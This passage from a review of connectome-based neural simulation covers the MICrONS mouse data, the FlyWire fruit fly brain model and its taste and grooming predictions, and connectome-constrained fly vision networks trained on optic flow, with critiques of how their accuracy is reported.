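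*An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* describes the dendrites of more than 30,000 neurons in the same volume and tests whether barcodes can predict one aspect of their shape. In layer 4, a middle layer that receives much of the input from the eyes, some neurons have lower dendrites that stay out of the layer beneath. The barcodes predicted how strongly a neuron showed this pattern with a correlation of 0.41. Depth again explains much of the effect. It accounted for 21% of the variation on its own, and adding the barcode raised this to 28%.

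Barcodes also provide the measure of feature similarity in the wiring rule. They predicted connections better than the preferred angle did, even among neurons that respond strongly to angles. These predictions give the expected number of synapses across many pairs of neurons, not whether a particular pair connects.

### From structure to function

A simulation of this circuit would need its actual connections, but the wiring rule gives only the probability that two neurons connect. Ding and colleagues tested the rule by building a model network that followed it and checking that connected pairs were as similar in the model as in the mouse. They then compared all the targets of a single neuron with one another. In three of the four types of projection, these targets were more alike in the mouse than in the model, so the real circuit has some organisation that a rule about pairs leaves out.

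The rule also doesn't establish the direction of cause. Neurons that fire together may strengthen their connections, as the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, and the team considers its results consistent with this. But connected neurons could also respond alike because one excites the other. Researchers can't use a map of one mouse at one moment to distinguish these explanations, and they can no longer switch the mouse's neurons on or off to find out.

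Geometry also accounts for some of the wiring. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, a 2026 paper, compares the MICrONS wiring with networks built from every place where a model neuron's axon passes close to a dendrite. It argues that non-random patterns can arise because each neuron is a continuous object in space, so an axon that reaches one cell is already near that cell's neighbours. An unusual pattern in a connectome is therefore not necessarily a sign of computation. The like-to-like studies use near misses to control for this in pairs of neurons, but more complicated patterns need their own controls.

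Missing inputs are probably the largest obstacle to simulating the volume. Each neuron receives thousands of synapses, many from axons that enter from elsewhere in the brain, and the map shows where such an axon ends but not which cell it came from. Bae and colleagues do not say how many inputs come from outside, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The 94 proofread excitatory axons they list average about 740 synapses each within the volume, and the proofread inhibitory axons average 2,754. If 15% of the 84,035 neurons are inhibitory and every neuron matches the average for its type, together they would make about 88 million synapses, roughly a quarter of the 337 million in the larger part of the volume. The true share is higher because many of the traced axons are incomplete. In the neurons that proofreaders had followed most thoroughly for the wiring study, a median of 43% of the axon's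 endings were points where they could no longer follow it. Still, most of the inputs probably come from cells outside the map, and anyone building a simulation would have to make up the activity of those cells.

A connectome-based model would also have to estimate the strength of each synapse. Electron microscopy shows a synapse's size, which tends to increase with its strength, but not the current that flows when the synapse is active. The dataset also lacks the activity of inhibitory neurons, although it maps their wiring.

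Researchers can still test specific ideas about the circuit. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that neurons that tolerate changes in an image get their input from simpler neurons that tolerate fewer. Zhiwei Ding and colleagues tested this by measuring how different two images could be and still excite the same neuron. Receiving neurons were more tolerant than the neurons that sent to them by 0.16 on the team's index, compared with 0.14 for pairs that came close without connecting. Less tolerant neurons also formed more synapses per millimetre of shared path. Both results fit the proposal, but the difference between 0.16 and 0.14 is small and the analysis includes only 19 sending neurons.

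Other work uses the data without trying to reproduce the circuit. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) studies how a network's pattern of connections makes its neurons' activity change at different speeds. It uses only proofread neurons from the MICrONS data, to make sure the connections are reliable. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the positions, connections and responses of MICrONS neurons to constrain artificial recurrent networks. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) uses 12,894 of the matched neurons to study whether a neuron's preferred angle and receptive field can be inferred from how its activity varies with that of other cells. It also uses recordings from 33 other mice and holds some animals back for testing, which MICrONS alone doesn't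 allow because all its wiring comes from a single mouse.

Recordings from a second mouse would not easily replace missing ones from the first. In a fruit fly, a cell type often consists of a few neurons that respond in similar ways and recur from one fly to the next, so researchers can combine one fly's connectome with recordings from others. In the mouse cortex, a single cell type contains a huge number of neurons that respond best to different stimuli. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that researchers studying the cortex need to record the activity and map the wiring of the same neurons.

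## The complete fruit fly connectome and a simulation built directly on it

Fly researchers can largely avoid the missing inputs that affect the MICrONS volume by mapping the whole brain. The synapse-rich part of a fruit fly's brain fills only 0.0175 cubic millimetres, less than a fiftieth of the MICrONS volume. In October 2024, *Nature* published a finished map of one fly's brain and a simulation that runs directly on it. The simulation uses one fitted parameter for the entire network.

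### Making the map

The map, known as FlyWire, comes from one adult female. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built from another group's electron microscope images of 40-nanometre slices, released in 2018. The project was open to any fly laboratory, and hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories joined. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge did much of the later work, with help from volunteers, including top players of an online neuron-tracing game. Proofreading took about 33 person-years.

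FlyWire contains 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them and more than 8,400 cell types. Most connections consist of fewer than ten synapses, although the strongest has more than 2,400. Dorkenwald and colleagues usually ignore connections with fewer than five synapses, which are more likely to be errors. That leaves 2.7 million connections. Software predicted from the images which of six neurotransmitters each neuron releases. A simulation needs this because the transmitter largely determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

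The map includes nearly all the neurons but fewer than half of the synapses. Software detected about 130 million synapses. The sending side is assigned to a proofread neuron for 94% of them, but the receiving side for only 45%, because most receiving sites lie on fine twigs that the software often failed to attach to a neuron. The team still expects to have found nearly all connections with more than nine synapses, so the missing synapses matter less than they would if strong connections were also missing.

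The images also leave out several things that a simulation needs:

- **Synaptic strength.** As with the mouse map, nobody measured the current each synapse passes. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.
- **Electrical synapses.** Gap junctions are too small to identify at this resolution.
- **Neuromodulation.** The transmitter predictions include dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, but not how these chemicals change the cells that receive them. They do not cover neuropeptides, another large group of signalling molecules.
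- **The nerve cord.** The map ends at the neck. About 1,300 neurons leave the brain for the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, and about 2,400 arrive from it, but the map shows only the parts of these cells that lie in the brain.

### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe its state, the voltage *v* and the synaptic input *g*, both in millivolts:

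d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*ᵣₑₛₜ)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 mV. If it rises past −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to rest and ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each target 1.8 milliseconds later and changes the target's *g* by an amount *w*:

*w* = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 mV

The sign is −1 if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is GABA or glutamate, which usually inhibit in the fly, and +1 otherwise. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, whatever its size or shape. Shiu and colleagues took these settings from earlier fly experiments and models. The only free parameter is the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they chose so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.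 They did no training, whereas other groups fit the unknown parameters by training the network on a task.

Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes 60 inhibitory synapses onto C. One spike from A adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to C's input *g*. The voltage rises much less than this, because *g* fades before the slower voltage can catch up. Solving the two equations gives the rise *t* milliseconds after the spike arrives:

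rise = (*w*/3) × (e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5))

The rise peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 × *w*, or 4.3 mV here. C reaches −47.7 mV and doesn't fire. If a second spike from A arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, the combined rise exceeds the 7 mV that C needs, and C fires. But if a spike from B arrives with A's second spike, it subtracts 60 × 0.275 = 16.5 mV from *g*. C's voltage then peaks only 5.9 mV above rest, and C doesn't fire.

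By the same formula, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only through a connection of about 160 synapses or more. Fewer than 16,000 of FlyWire's 2.7 million connections have 100 or more synapses, so almost every neuron in the model needs several incoming spikes close together to fire.

If B fires alone, C's voltage dips by 2.6 mV and nothing else in the network changes, because C was already silent. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no further effect anywhere in the model, and every neuron is silent until the researchers activate some of them. In each experiment, Shiu and colleagues sent random spikes into chosen neurons at a chosen average rate and recorded which others fired in 30 one-second runs. Activity stays fairly contained, with only a few hundred neurons responding in the sugar experiment. This is partly why *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome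 on Loihi 2* (2025) uses that experiment to check its implementation of the model on a brain-inspired chip.

### Predictions about taste

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so researchers can tell whether MN9 is active by watching the fly. The whole pathway from taste to movement lies in the head, which makes it a good test for a model without a nerve cord.

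When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled networks. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9.

For a broader test, the team used flies in which red light activates one chosen cell type. They found 106 such cell types in the FlyWire map and activated each in the model at 50 spikes a second. The model predicted that 11 would make MN9 fire. In living flies, activating ten of those 11 made the flies lift the proboscis. Activating four of the 95 cell types that the model predicted would have no effect also made them lift it.

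The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons named after their receptor, Ir94e, would suppress MN9, though less completely than bitter-sensing neurons did. This was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The team tested the prediction by activating each group with light while offering sugar to living flies. Both groups reduced the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to strong sugar, as predicted.

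For water, the model predicted a pathway that shares most of its neurons with the sugar pathway. Calcium imaging confirmed that two neurons predicted to respond to water did so. In thirsty flies, silencing reduced drinking responses for five of the six cell types that the model predicted were necessary, compared with one of the five that it predicted were unnecessary.

### Predictions about grooming

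The team also tested the model beyond feeding, on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. In the simulation, they activated 147 touch- and vibration-sensing neurons in the antennae and looked for neurons that drive aDN1, one of the cells that carry the grooming command out of the brain. The model identified a handful of neurons, including members of each type that earlier experiments had found to be important.

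The model also distinguished two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F. Both connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but only JO-CE neurons activated it strongly in the model. Calcium imaging in living flies showed the same difference. A possible explanation is that JO-F neurons also excite three inhibitory cells that suppress aBN1. Silencing those three cells in the simulation let JO-F neurons activate aBN1, but the team had not tested this in a fly.

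### What the 91% figure counts

The model is often said to be 91% accurate. This figure is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments, and the experiment with 106 cell types supplied almost two-thirds of them. Without it, Shiu and colleagues report 84%. Their percentages imply the following counts:

| Tests | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of 106 cell types | 106 | 101 | 95% |
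| All other tests | 58 | 49 | 84% |
| Total | 164 | 150 | 91% |

In the large experiment, 92 of the 106 cell types had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87% accurate. A better measure than accuracy is how well the model identified the 14 cell types that did move the proboscis. It found ten of them, with one false alarm, which is far better than chance.

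The 164 predictions mostly concern whether a neuron responds, activates another or is necessary for a behaviour, so getting 91% of them right does not mean the model reproduces 91% of the fly's brain activity or behaviour. Shiu and colleagues consider the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate. Some of the tests also used results known before the model existed, and the team had set the free parameter using the sugar pathway. The grooming circuit and the Ir94e result are therefore stronger evidence than the sugar responses.

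The results don't depend on finely tuning the strength per synapse. Changing it by 30% in either direction, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, lowered accuracy only to between 85% and 88%. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the large experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

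### Why such a simple model works

Because the same cell types recur from one fly to the next, researchers can simulate one fly and test the predictions on others. The FlyWire team compared their map with a partial map of another female fly's brain and found that the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched.

The circuits also have short paths from sensation to movement. Sugar-sensing neurons can reach MN9 through a single relay neuron, and the grooming signal passes through one or two layers before it leaves the brain. Errors in synaptic strength therefore have few steps in which to accumulate, and a yes-or-no prediction can be correct despite them. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) analyzed the FlyWire map in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* and found evidence that many small, largely independent circuits generate the brain's activity.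 If so, a model could get one circuit right while the rest of the simulated brain remains unrealistically silent. But their analysis assumes that activity spreads linearly and in proportion to synapse counts, so it cannot confirm the assumption the Shiu model depends on.

Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring neurons' real effects on each other instead. Researchers would stimulate chosen neurons with random patterns of light, record how others respond, and use the connectome as a starting estimate of the effects. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs connect, so the map rules out nearly all possible direct effects in advance. In simulations, using the connectome this way reduced the data needed at least tenfold.

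### Where it should fail

The model's silent baseline causes errors wherever one inhibitory neuron acts by suppressing another. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that in turn inhibits part of the feeding pathway, so in a fly it probably works by lifting that inhibition. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

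The model also lacks internal states such as hunger and thirst, which change how taste neurons and their partners respond. A researcher can only imitate these states by changing the input. The model leaves out neuropeptide signals as well. The team suspected that Usnea, a cell type that matters for feeding in flies but not in the model, signals this way. When they disabled a gene that Usnea needs to produce neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

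The simulation cannot learn because its connection strengths never change. One fly's connectome is also a less reliable guide to other flies in the case of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, because wiring there varies more between individuals. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation of this kind as "a twin of the wiring", run under assumed dynamics in a single state. Nobody fitted the simulation to recordings from the mapped fly, so it is not a digital twin in the sense used for the mouse models.

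Researchers have still used the model to make discoveries beyond its original tests. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a companion study in which it helped identify separate circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations. The model can predict which neurons command the stop, but not how the legs carry it out, because the neurons that control the leg muscles are in the nerve cord, which the model does not include.

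### Adding the nerve cord

Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes the map of a female. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) describes the map of a male. According to the team's preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the male map contains 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types.

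| Map | Neurons | Proofreading | Synapses with both cells identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female brain | 139,255 | 33 person-years | about 42% |
| Female brain and nerve cord | about 156,000 | 38.6 person-years | 18% |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 40% |

The last column shows that the British research funder UKRI exaggerated in its announcement, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, when it said that the scientists mapped "every connection". The main advance is that the neurons running through the neck are intact. Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told Janelia, the American research campus that co-led the work, that the map "lets us get from eyes to legs in one go".

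The nerve cord adds the motor neurons of the legs and wings to a simulation, so the model can produce commands for a body. It also adds the sensory signals that return from that body. These signals seem essential, because in the female map the strongest influences on motor neurons generally come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. A brain-only model leaves out most of these local loops.

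Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the female connectome with Shiu's equations and settings unchanged. They tested 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed, including the pathways for sugar and bitter tastes and the visual trigger for escape. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the target neuron's input.

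Several failures had identifiable causes. The giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers the escape jump, did not activate its motor neuron, because in a fly much of that signal passes through gap junctions. The pathway worked when the team added a connection by hand to represent them. Two of the seven successes are also doubtful. In a living fly, a steering neuron called DNa02 turns the body towards the side it sits on by shortening the strides of the legs on that side. The simulated network was silent, so DNa02 had no leg activity to reduce and increased activity on that side. This met the team's criterion, but it would turn the simulated body the wrong way. The other steering pathway that passed has the same problem.

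The fitted strength per synapse also transferred poorly. In Shiu's simulation, driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire strongly. In Minnick and colleagues' network, the same input produced no MN9 spikes, and driving the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second made MN9 fire only about twice a second. This is probably because the two maps detect different shares of the real synapses, so 0.275 mV per counted synapse implies a different strength per real synapse in each.

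The team then connected the network to a simulated body and tested it in arenas with smells and obstacles. It reached 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% for a network with shuffled connections. However, a hand-written rule calculated the turns from the difference in odour between left and right. The connectome mainly supplied one number, which set whether the fly approached or avoided the smell and how strongly. Philip Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, which claimed in 2026 to have uploaded a fly.

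Minnick and colleagues also added a simple form of learning, in which a punishment signal weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. After training, the simulated fly avoided an odour it had approached before. But it learned almost the same avoidance when the punishment came without the odour. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main neurons, but in the model about 68% fired for any odour. Once active, these neurons kept firing even without an odour. The main cause was a self-sustaining loop of excitation earlier in the smell pathway, where flies rely partly on electrical synapses. The simulated fly learned to avoid the odour specifically only after the team reduced one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

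## A fly vision model that combines wiring with a task

The simulations by Shiu, Minnick and their colleagues give every neuron the same threshold and every synapse the same strength, because nobody has measured the real values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found values by training instead. They built a network from the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion and adjusted the properties of its neurons and synapses until it could detect motion in film clips. They then compared the simulated neurons with published recordings that they had not used in training.

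### The network

The optic lobe, which processes signals from a fly's eye, is very repetitive. The eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and behind each lies a column of neurons with much the same cell types and connections as its neighbours. The team therefore didn't need a complete map. They combined two partial electron microscope datasets with 1,801 neurons between them, worked out the typical wiring within and between columns, and repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. It represents a typical optic lobe rather than the exact wiring of any one fly.

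Many neurons this close to the eye don't fire spikes. They release more transmitter as their voltage rises, so the team modelled the voltage *V* of each neuron *i* directly:

*τ* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*V*ⱼ) + *V*ᵣₑₛₜ + *e*ᵢ

The time constant *τ* sets how quickly the neuron responds, and *V*ᵣₑₛₜ is its resting voltage. The input from light, *e*, is zero except in the photoreceptors. The function *f* leaves positive voltages unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron below zero sends nothing. The weight *w* of a connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is a product of three numbers:

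*w*ᵢⱼ = *α* × *σ* × *N*

*N* is the number of synapses in the map. The sign *σ* is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The team inferred it mostly from the genes each cell type expresses. The strength per synapse, *α*, is unknown.

Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of 0.5. It receives 10 excitatory synapses, with an *α* of 0.02, from a neuron at voltage 3, and 5 inhibitory synapses, with an *α* of 0.04, from a neuron at voltage 1. It settles at 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.9. If training doubles the inhibitory *α*, the neuron settles at 0.7. The time constant affects only how long the voltage takes to settle, not where it settles, but motion detection depends on such delays.

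### From two billion unknowns to 734

If any neuron could connect to any other with any strength, a network of this size would have more than two billion unknown numbers. Lappalainen and colleagues show how each assumption reduces the total.

| Assumption added | Numbers left to find |
|---|---|
| None | about 2.2 billion |
| All columns share the same wiring, and cells of one type share their settings | 3,046,355 |
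| Connections reach at most five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairings of cell types found in the map connect | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to synapse count, with one *α* per pairing | 734 |

The 734 free parameters are 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 values of *α*. The model has 64 cell types, but one of them, CT1, is so large that the team modelled it as two compartments, each with its own time constant and resting voltage. The signs and synapse counts stay fixed.

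The eye's repetitive structure reduces the number of free parameters by far the most, because it lets 721 columns share one set. The measured wiring then cuts this number from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Sharing parameters within a cell type would still help in a brain area without repeating columns, provided that cells of the same type are alike.

### Training on an animated film

The team trained the network to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which the pattern at each point in an image is moving. The training clips came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known exactly.

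The software converts each frame to grey, averages its brightness at 721 points arranged like the facets of the eye, and feeds these values to the simulated photoreceptors. The activity spreads through the network in steps of 20 milliseconds. A second, much smaller network called the decoder then reads the voltages of 34 cell types and outputs the arrows.

The decoder receives only the voltages at a single instant and has no memory. Motion is a change over time, so the decoder cannot detect it unless the fly network has already compared the present image with earlier ones. This keeps the decoder from doing the computation that the team wanted to study in the fly network.

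At each training step, an algorithm measures the gap between the estimated and true arrows, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The team repeated this about 250,000 times, adjusting the decoder along with the 734 parameters. An additional penalty discouraged settings that left neurons silent or made their activity grow out of control. The team trained 50 such models, which share the same wiring and task but ended up with different parameters.

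The trained models are not very good at estimating optic flow. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested ten of them on *Sintel* clips and found an average error of 1,132.7, compared with 1,209.6 for a program that always reports no motion. An ordinary convolutional network with the same number of parameters, decoder included, had an error of 1,098.7. Some of the test clips may have been in the fly models' training data, which could have given them an advantage. But Lappalainen and colleagues were less interested in accurate optic flow than in whether training would bring the simulated neurons closer to the roles they have in a fly.

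### Comparison with recordings from flies

The team compared the models with neural recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons (ON cells) are excited when light gets brighter, and others (OFF cells) when it gets dimmer. The simplest test was whether the models predicted this contrast preference, which experiments had established for 32 of the modeled cell types. The median response across the ensemble was correct for all 32, and the single model with the lowest task error was correct for 30.

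Predicting direction selectivity is a harder test. T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons in the fly's visual system that respond selectively to one direction of motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, labelled a to d, which prefer four different directions. The ensemble correctly predicted that both types are selective for motion and which kind of edge each prefers. It also correctly predicted that the neurons that provide their input are not direction-selective, so T4 and T5 must compute direction themselves.

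The better models detect the direction of motion in much the same way as flies. A T4c cell, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its receptive field and delayed inhibition from above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but the delay makes it arrive at about the same time as the excitation and cancel much of it. Experiments in living flies had found the same arrangement.

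The models also made mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to small flashes of light in a cell type called Tm4. They predicted that another type, TmY3, detects motion independently of T4 and T5. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer called this one of the most exciting findings and asked the team to test it in flies, but the published paper still presents it as a possibility.

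### What the wiring and the task each contribute

To see which ingredients mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues built models with less information. One kept the wiring but gave the neurons and synapses random settings, and only its decoder was trained. For others, they trained the network but withheld parts of the map, so training had to determine the missing parts as well.

| Information given to the model | ON or OFF preference | Selectivity for motion | Preferred direction |
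|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and task | good | good | good |
| Full wiring, no training of the network | good | poor | poor |
| Signs, cell-to-cell connections and task, but no synapse counts | good | good | poor |
| Task and a list of which cell types connect | poor | poor | poor |

Training on the task therefore contributed little to the perfect score on contrast preference. A cell's preference depends mainly on how many times inhibition has reversed the signal on its way from the eye, and the signs of the connections provide this information. Motion selectivity is better evidence for the method, because the models needed both the wiring and the training to predict it.

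According to the paper's abstract, measurements of "only the connectivity" allow predictions of neural activity. One reviewer objected that this is incorrect, since training also uses knowledge of what the circuit does. The objection seems right, and the model also uses synapse signs, which come from gene expression rather than from the wiring map. The authors replied that they had wanted to find out how far they could get without recording neurons, and had not meant to suggest that recordings are unnecessary.

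Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because most neurons in a fly connect to few others, which leaves fewer ways of doing the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. After training one network, they gave a second network the first one's connections and their signs, but not their strengths. They trained the second network on the same digits and compared the responses of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%.

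Another reviewer questioned the comparison. In a densely connected network, few connections distinguish one neuron from another, so two networks can use the same mechanism but assign its parts to different neurons. The low correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that the second network had found a different mechanism, but it would still be a problem for someone who wants to predict a particular neuron's activity.

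### Different parameters can solve the same problem

The 50 models have the same wiring and perform the task about equally well, but their neurons often behave differently. When the team compared how T4c cells responded to film clips, the models fell into three groups. The cells preferred upward motion in the first group, as they do in a fly, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only 0.4% higher in the models whose T4c cells preferred downward motion than in those that matched the fly.

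The reversal occurs because Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides, have swapped preferences in the reversed models. In a fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell. With the swap, the delayed inhibition that follows a bright edge comes from the opposite side. Because the decoder trains together with the network, it can probably learn to treat a reversed T4c cell as a sign of downward motion with almost no loss in performance.

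Dhawan measured how common such errors are across the ensemble. Each of the 50 models has eight T4 and T5 subtypes, which gives 400 preferred directions. Only 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction in a real fly, compared with about 100 expected from random directions. In the ten models ranked best in the release, 51 of 80 passed a similar test. The earlier success is therefore partly due to selection, since Lappalainen and colleagues concentrated on their ten best models.

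In the original ensembles, models with lower task error also tended to have more realistic motion selectivity (a correlation of 0.60), which gave some support for selecting models by task error. But task error may not be a dependable guide. Karaneen and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained the ensembles under nominally identical conditions and found that the groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the fly. Small changes in the error could also change how the groups ranked.

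The models can also differ in which neurons they depend on. Dhawan switched off the output of all the T4 and T5 cells and tested each model on eight clips of moving stripes. This cut 40 models to at most two correct responses. Two models still got at least six right, so they must have been getting information about motion through other cells. The test is imperfect because it also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, but it shows that the same intervention can have very different effects on models with the same wiring and similar task performance.

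Biological neurons also have this ambiguity. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes how neurons with very different internal properties can produce similar activity in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance.

### How many recordings would settle it

One measurement can rule out many models. If researchers discard every model in which T4c doesn't prefer upward motion, the remaining models also have the correct contrast preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a general theory of how much such measurements help.

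Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used one artificial network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their gain (how strongly a neuron responds to a given input) and bias (a constant added to its input). They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

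A simplified example, which leaves out the feedback and biases in their networks, shows why this can work. Suppose every neuron in a circuit responds to some mixture of two shared signals, *x* and *y*, that vary independently. The wiring gives the mixture, but each neuron multiplies it by an unknown gain:

| Neuron | Input known from wiring | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | yes |
| B | *y* | yes |
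| C | *x* + *y* | yes |
| D | *x* + 2*y* | no |

Suppose A's true gain is 2 and B's is 1, so the recordings show A = 2*x* and B = *y*. From these two recordings alone, researchers can't tell whether A has a high gain or *x* is a strong signal. But they find that C's activity follows ½A + B, and the wiring shows that C receives *x* and *y* equally, so A's gain must be twice B's. D receives *x* + 2*y*, so its activity must follow ½A + 2B. The researchers can now predict when D will be active and how its activity will rise and fall, but not its absolute level, because they still don't know its gain.

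The same three recordings would be enough for a thousand more neurons, as long as these also respond only to *x* and *y*. If there were a third independent signal, the researchers would need a fourth recording. Without the wiring, they wouldn't know D's mixture even if they recorded every other neuron.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same pattern in more realistic networks, including two based on fly connectomes. One was a circuit that controls movement in larvae, and the other was the adult's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. The number of neurons they needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent signals), not on the size of the network. When the student also had to learn the connections, it failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. Researchers can also use the theory to suggest which neurons would be most informative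 to record.

This is encouraging for large brains, but the assumptions are generous. The student is given the teacher's connections, whereas the fly vision model started with 604 unknown values of *α*. The student's neurons also follow the same kind of equation as the teacher's, but nobody knows how closely the simple equations in these models match a real fly neuron.

Whole-brain activity may also be high-dimensional. In Pospisil and colleagues' linear analysis of the FlyWire map, each pattern of activity has an eigenvalue that determines how quickly it fades, and the thousandth most persistent pattern still had an eigenvalue about a tenth as large as that of the most persistent. If this is a fair guide, a whole-brain model might need recordings from thousands of neurons. However, the analysis assumes that every neuron receives independent random input, and a fly engaged in a single behaviour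 may use far fewer patterns.

### Fitting models to recordings

The obvious next step is to train a connectome-constrained model on recordings, alone or together with a task. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes one attempt, BrainTrace, which applied a new training method to a spiking network based on FlyWire. BrainTrace models the resting activity of whole brain regions and how closely activity in different regions is correlated. This is much coarser than predicting the activity of individual neurons, and many different neuron settings could probably produce the same regional averages.

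The paper's experiment shows why a task may be a weak constraint on a large model. It trained a network with the fly's connections, and one adjustable number per connection, to do sums such as 38 + 45. With so many free parameters, a network with a brain's wiring can apparently learn tasks unrelated to what the brain does, so good performance is little evidence that the simulated neurons play the same roles as the real ones.

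Lappalainen and colleagues' approach would need far fewer free parameters. In their reply to the reviewers, they estimated that a model of the whole fly brain would have about 38,835: two for each of some 4,200 cell types, and one for each of 30,435 connections between types. Without the connectome there would be about 17 billion. But no task is to the entire brain what optic flow is to the visual system. Researchers would have to train the model on a large set of tasks and hope that together they were enough to determine the right solution, or rely much more on recordings.

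A model that works with one map of a circuit may not work with another map of the same circuit. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained models of the fly's compass on nine versions of its wiring, which came from four flies and from different ways of processing the same fly's data. A trained model could stop working when moved to another version, and differences in processing could matter as much as differences between flies. Training had apparently fitted the parameters to the errors in a particular map as well as to the circuit.

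### Brains that depend more on learning

The method should carry over most easily to circuits that, like the optic lobe, have repeating structure, well-defined cell types and a known function. The mammalian retina is a natural candidate. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) argues that a complete retinal connectome would be extremely informative but would probably leave too many unknown parameters for a model built from wiring alone, and suggests Lappalainen and colleagues' combination of wiring and task as a possible solution. A reviewer worried that most neurons elsewhere in the brain fire spikes, but this seems less serious now that researchers have ways to train spiking networks.

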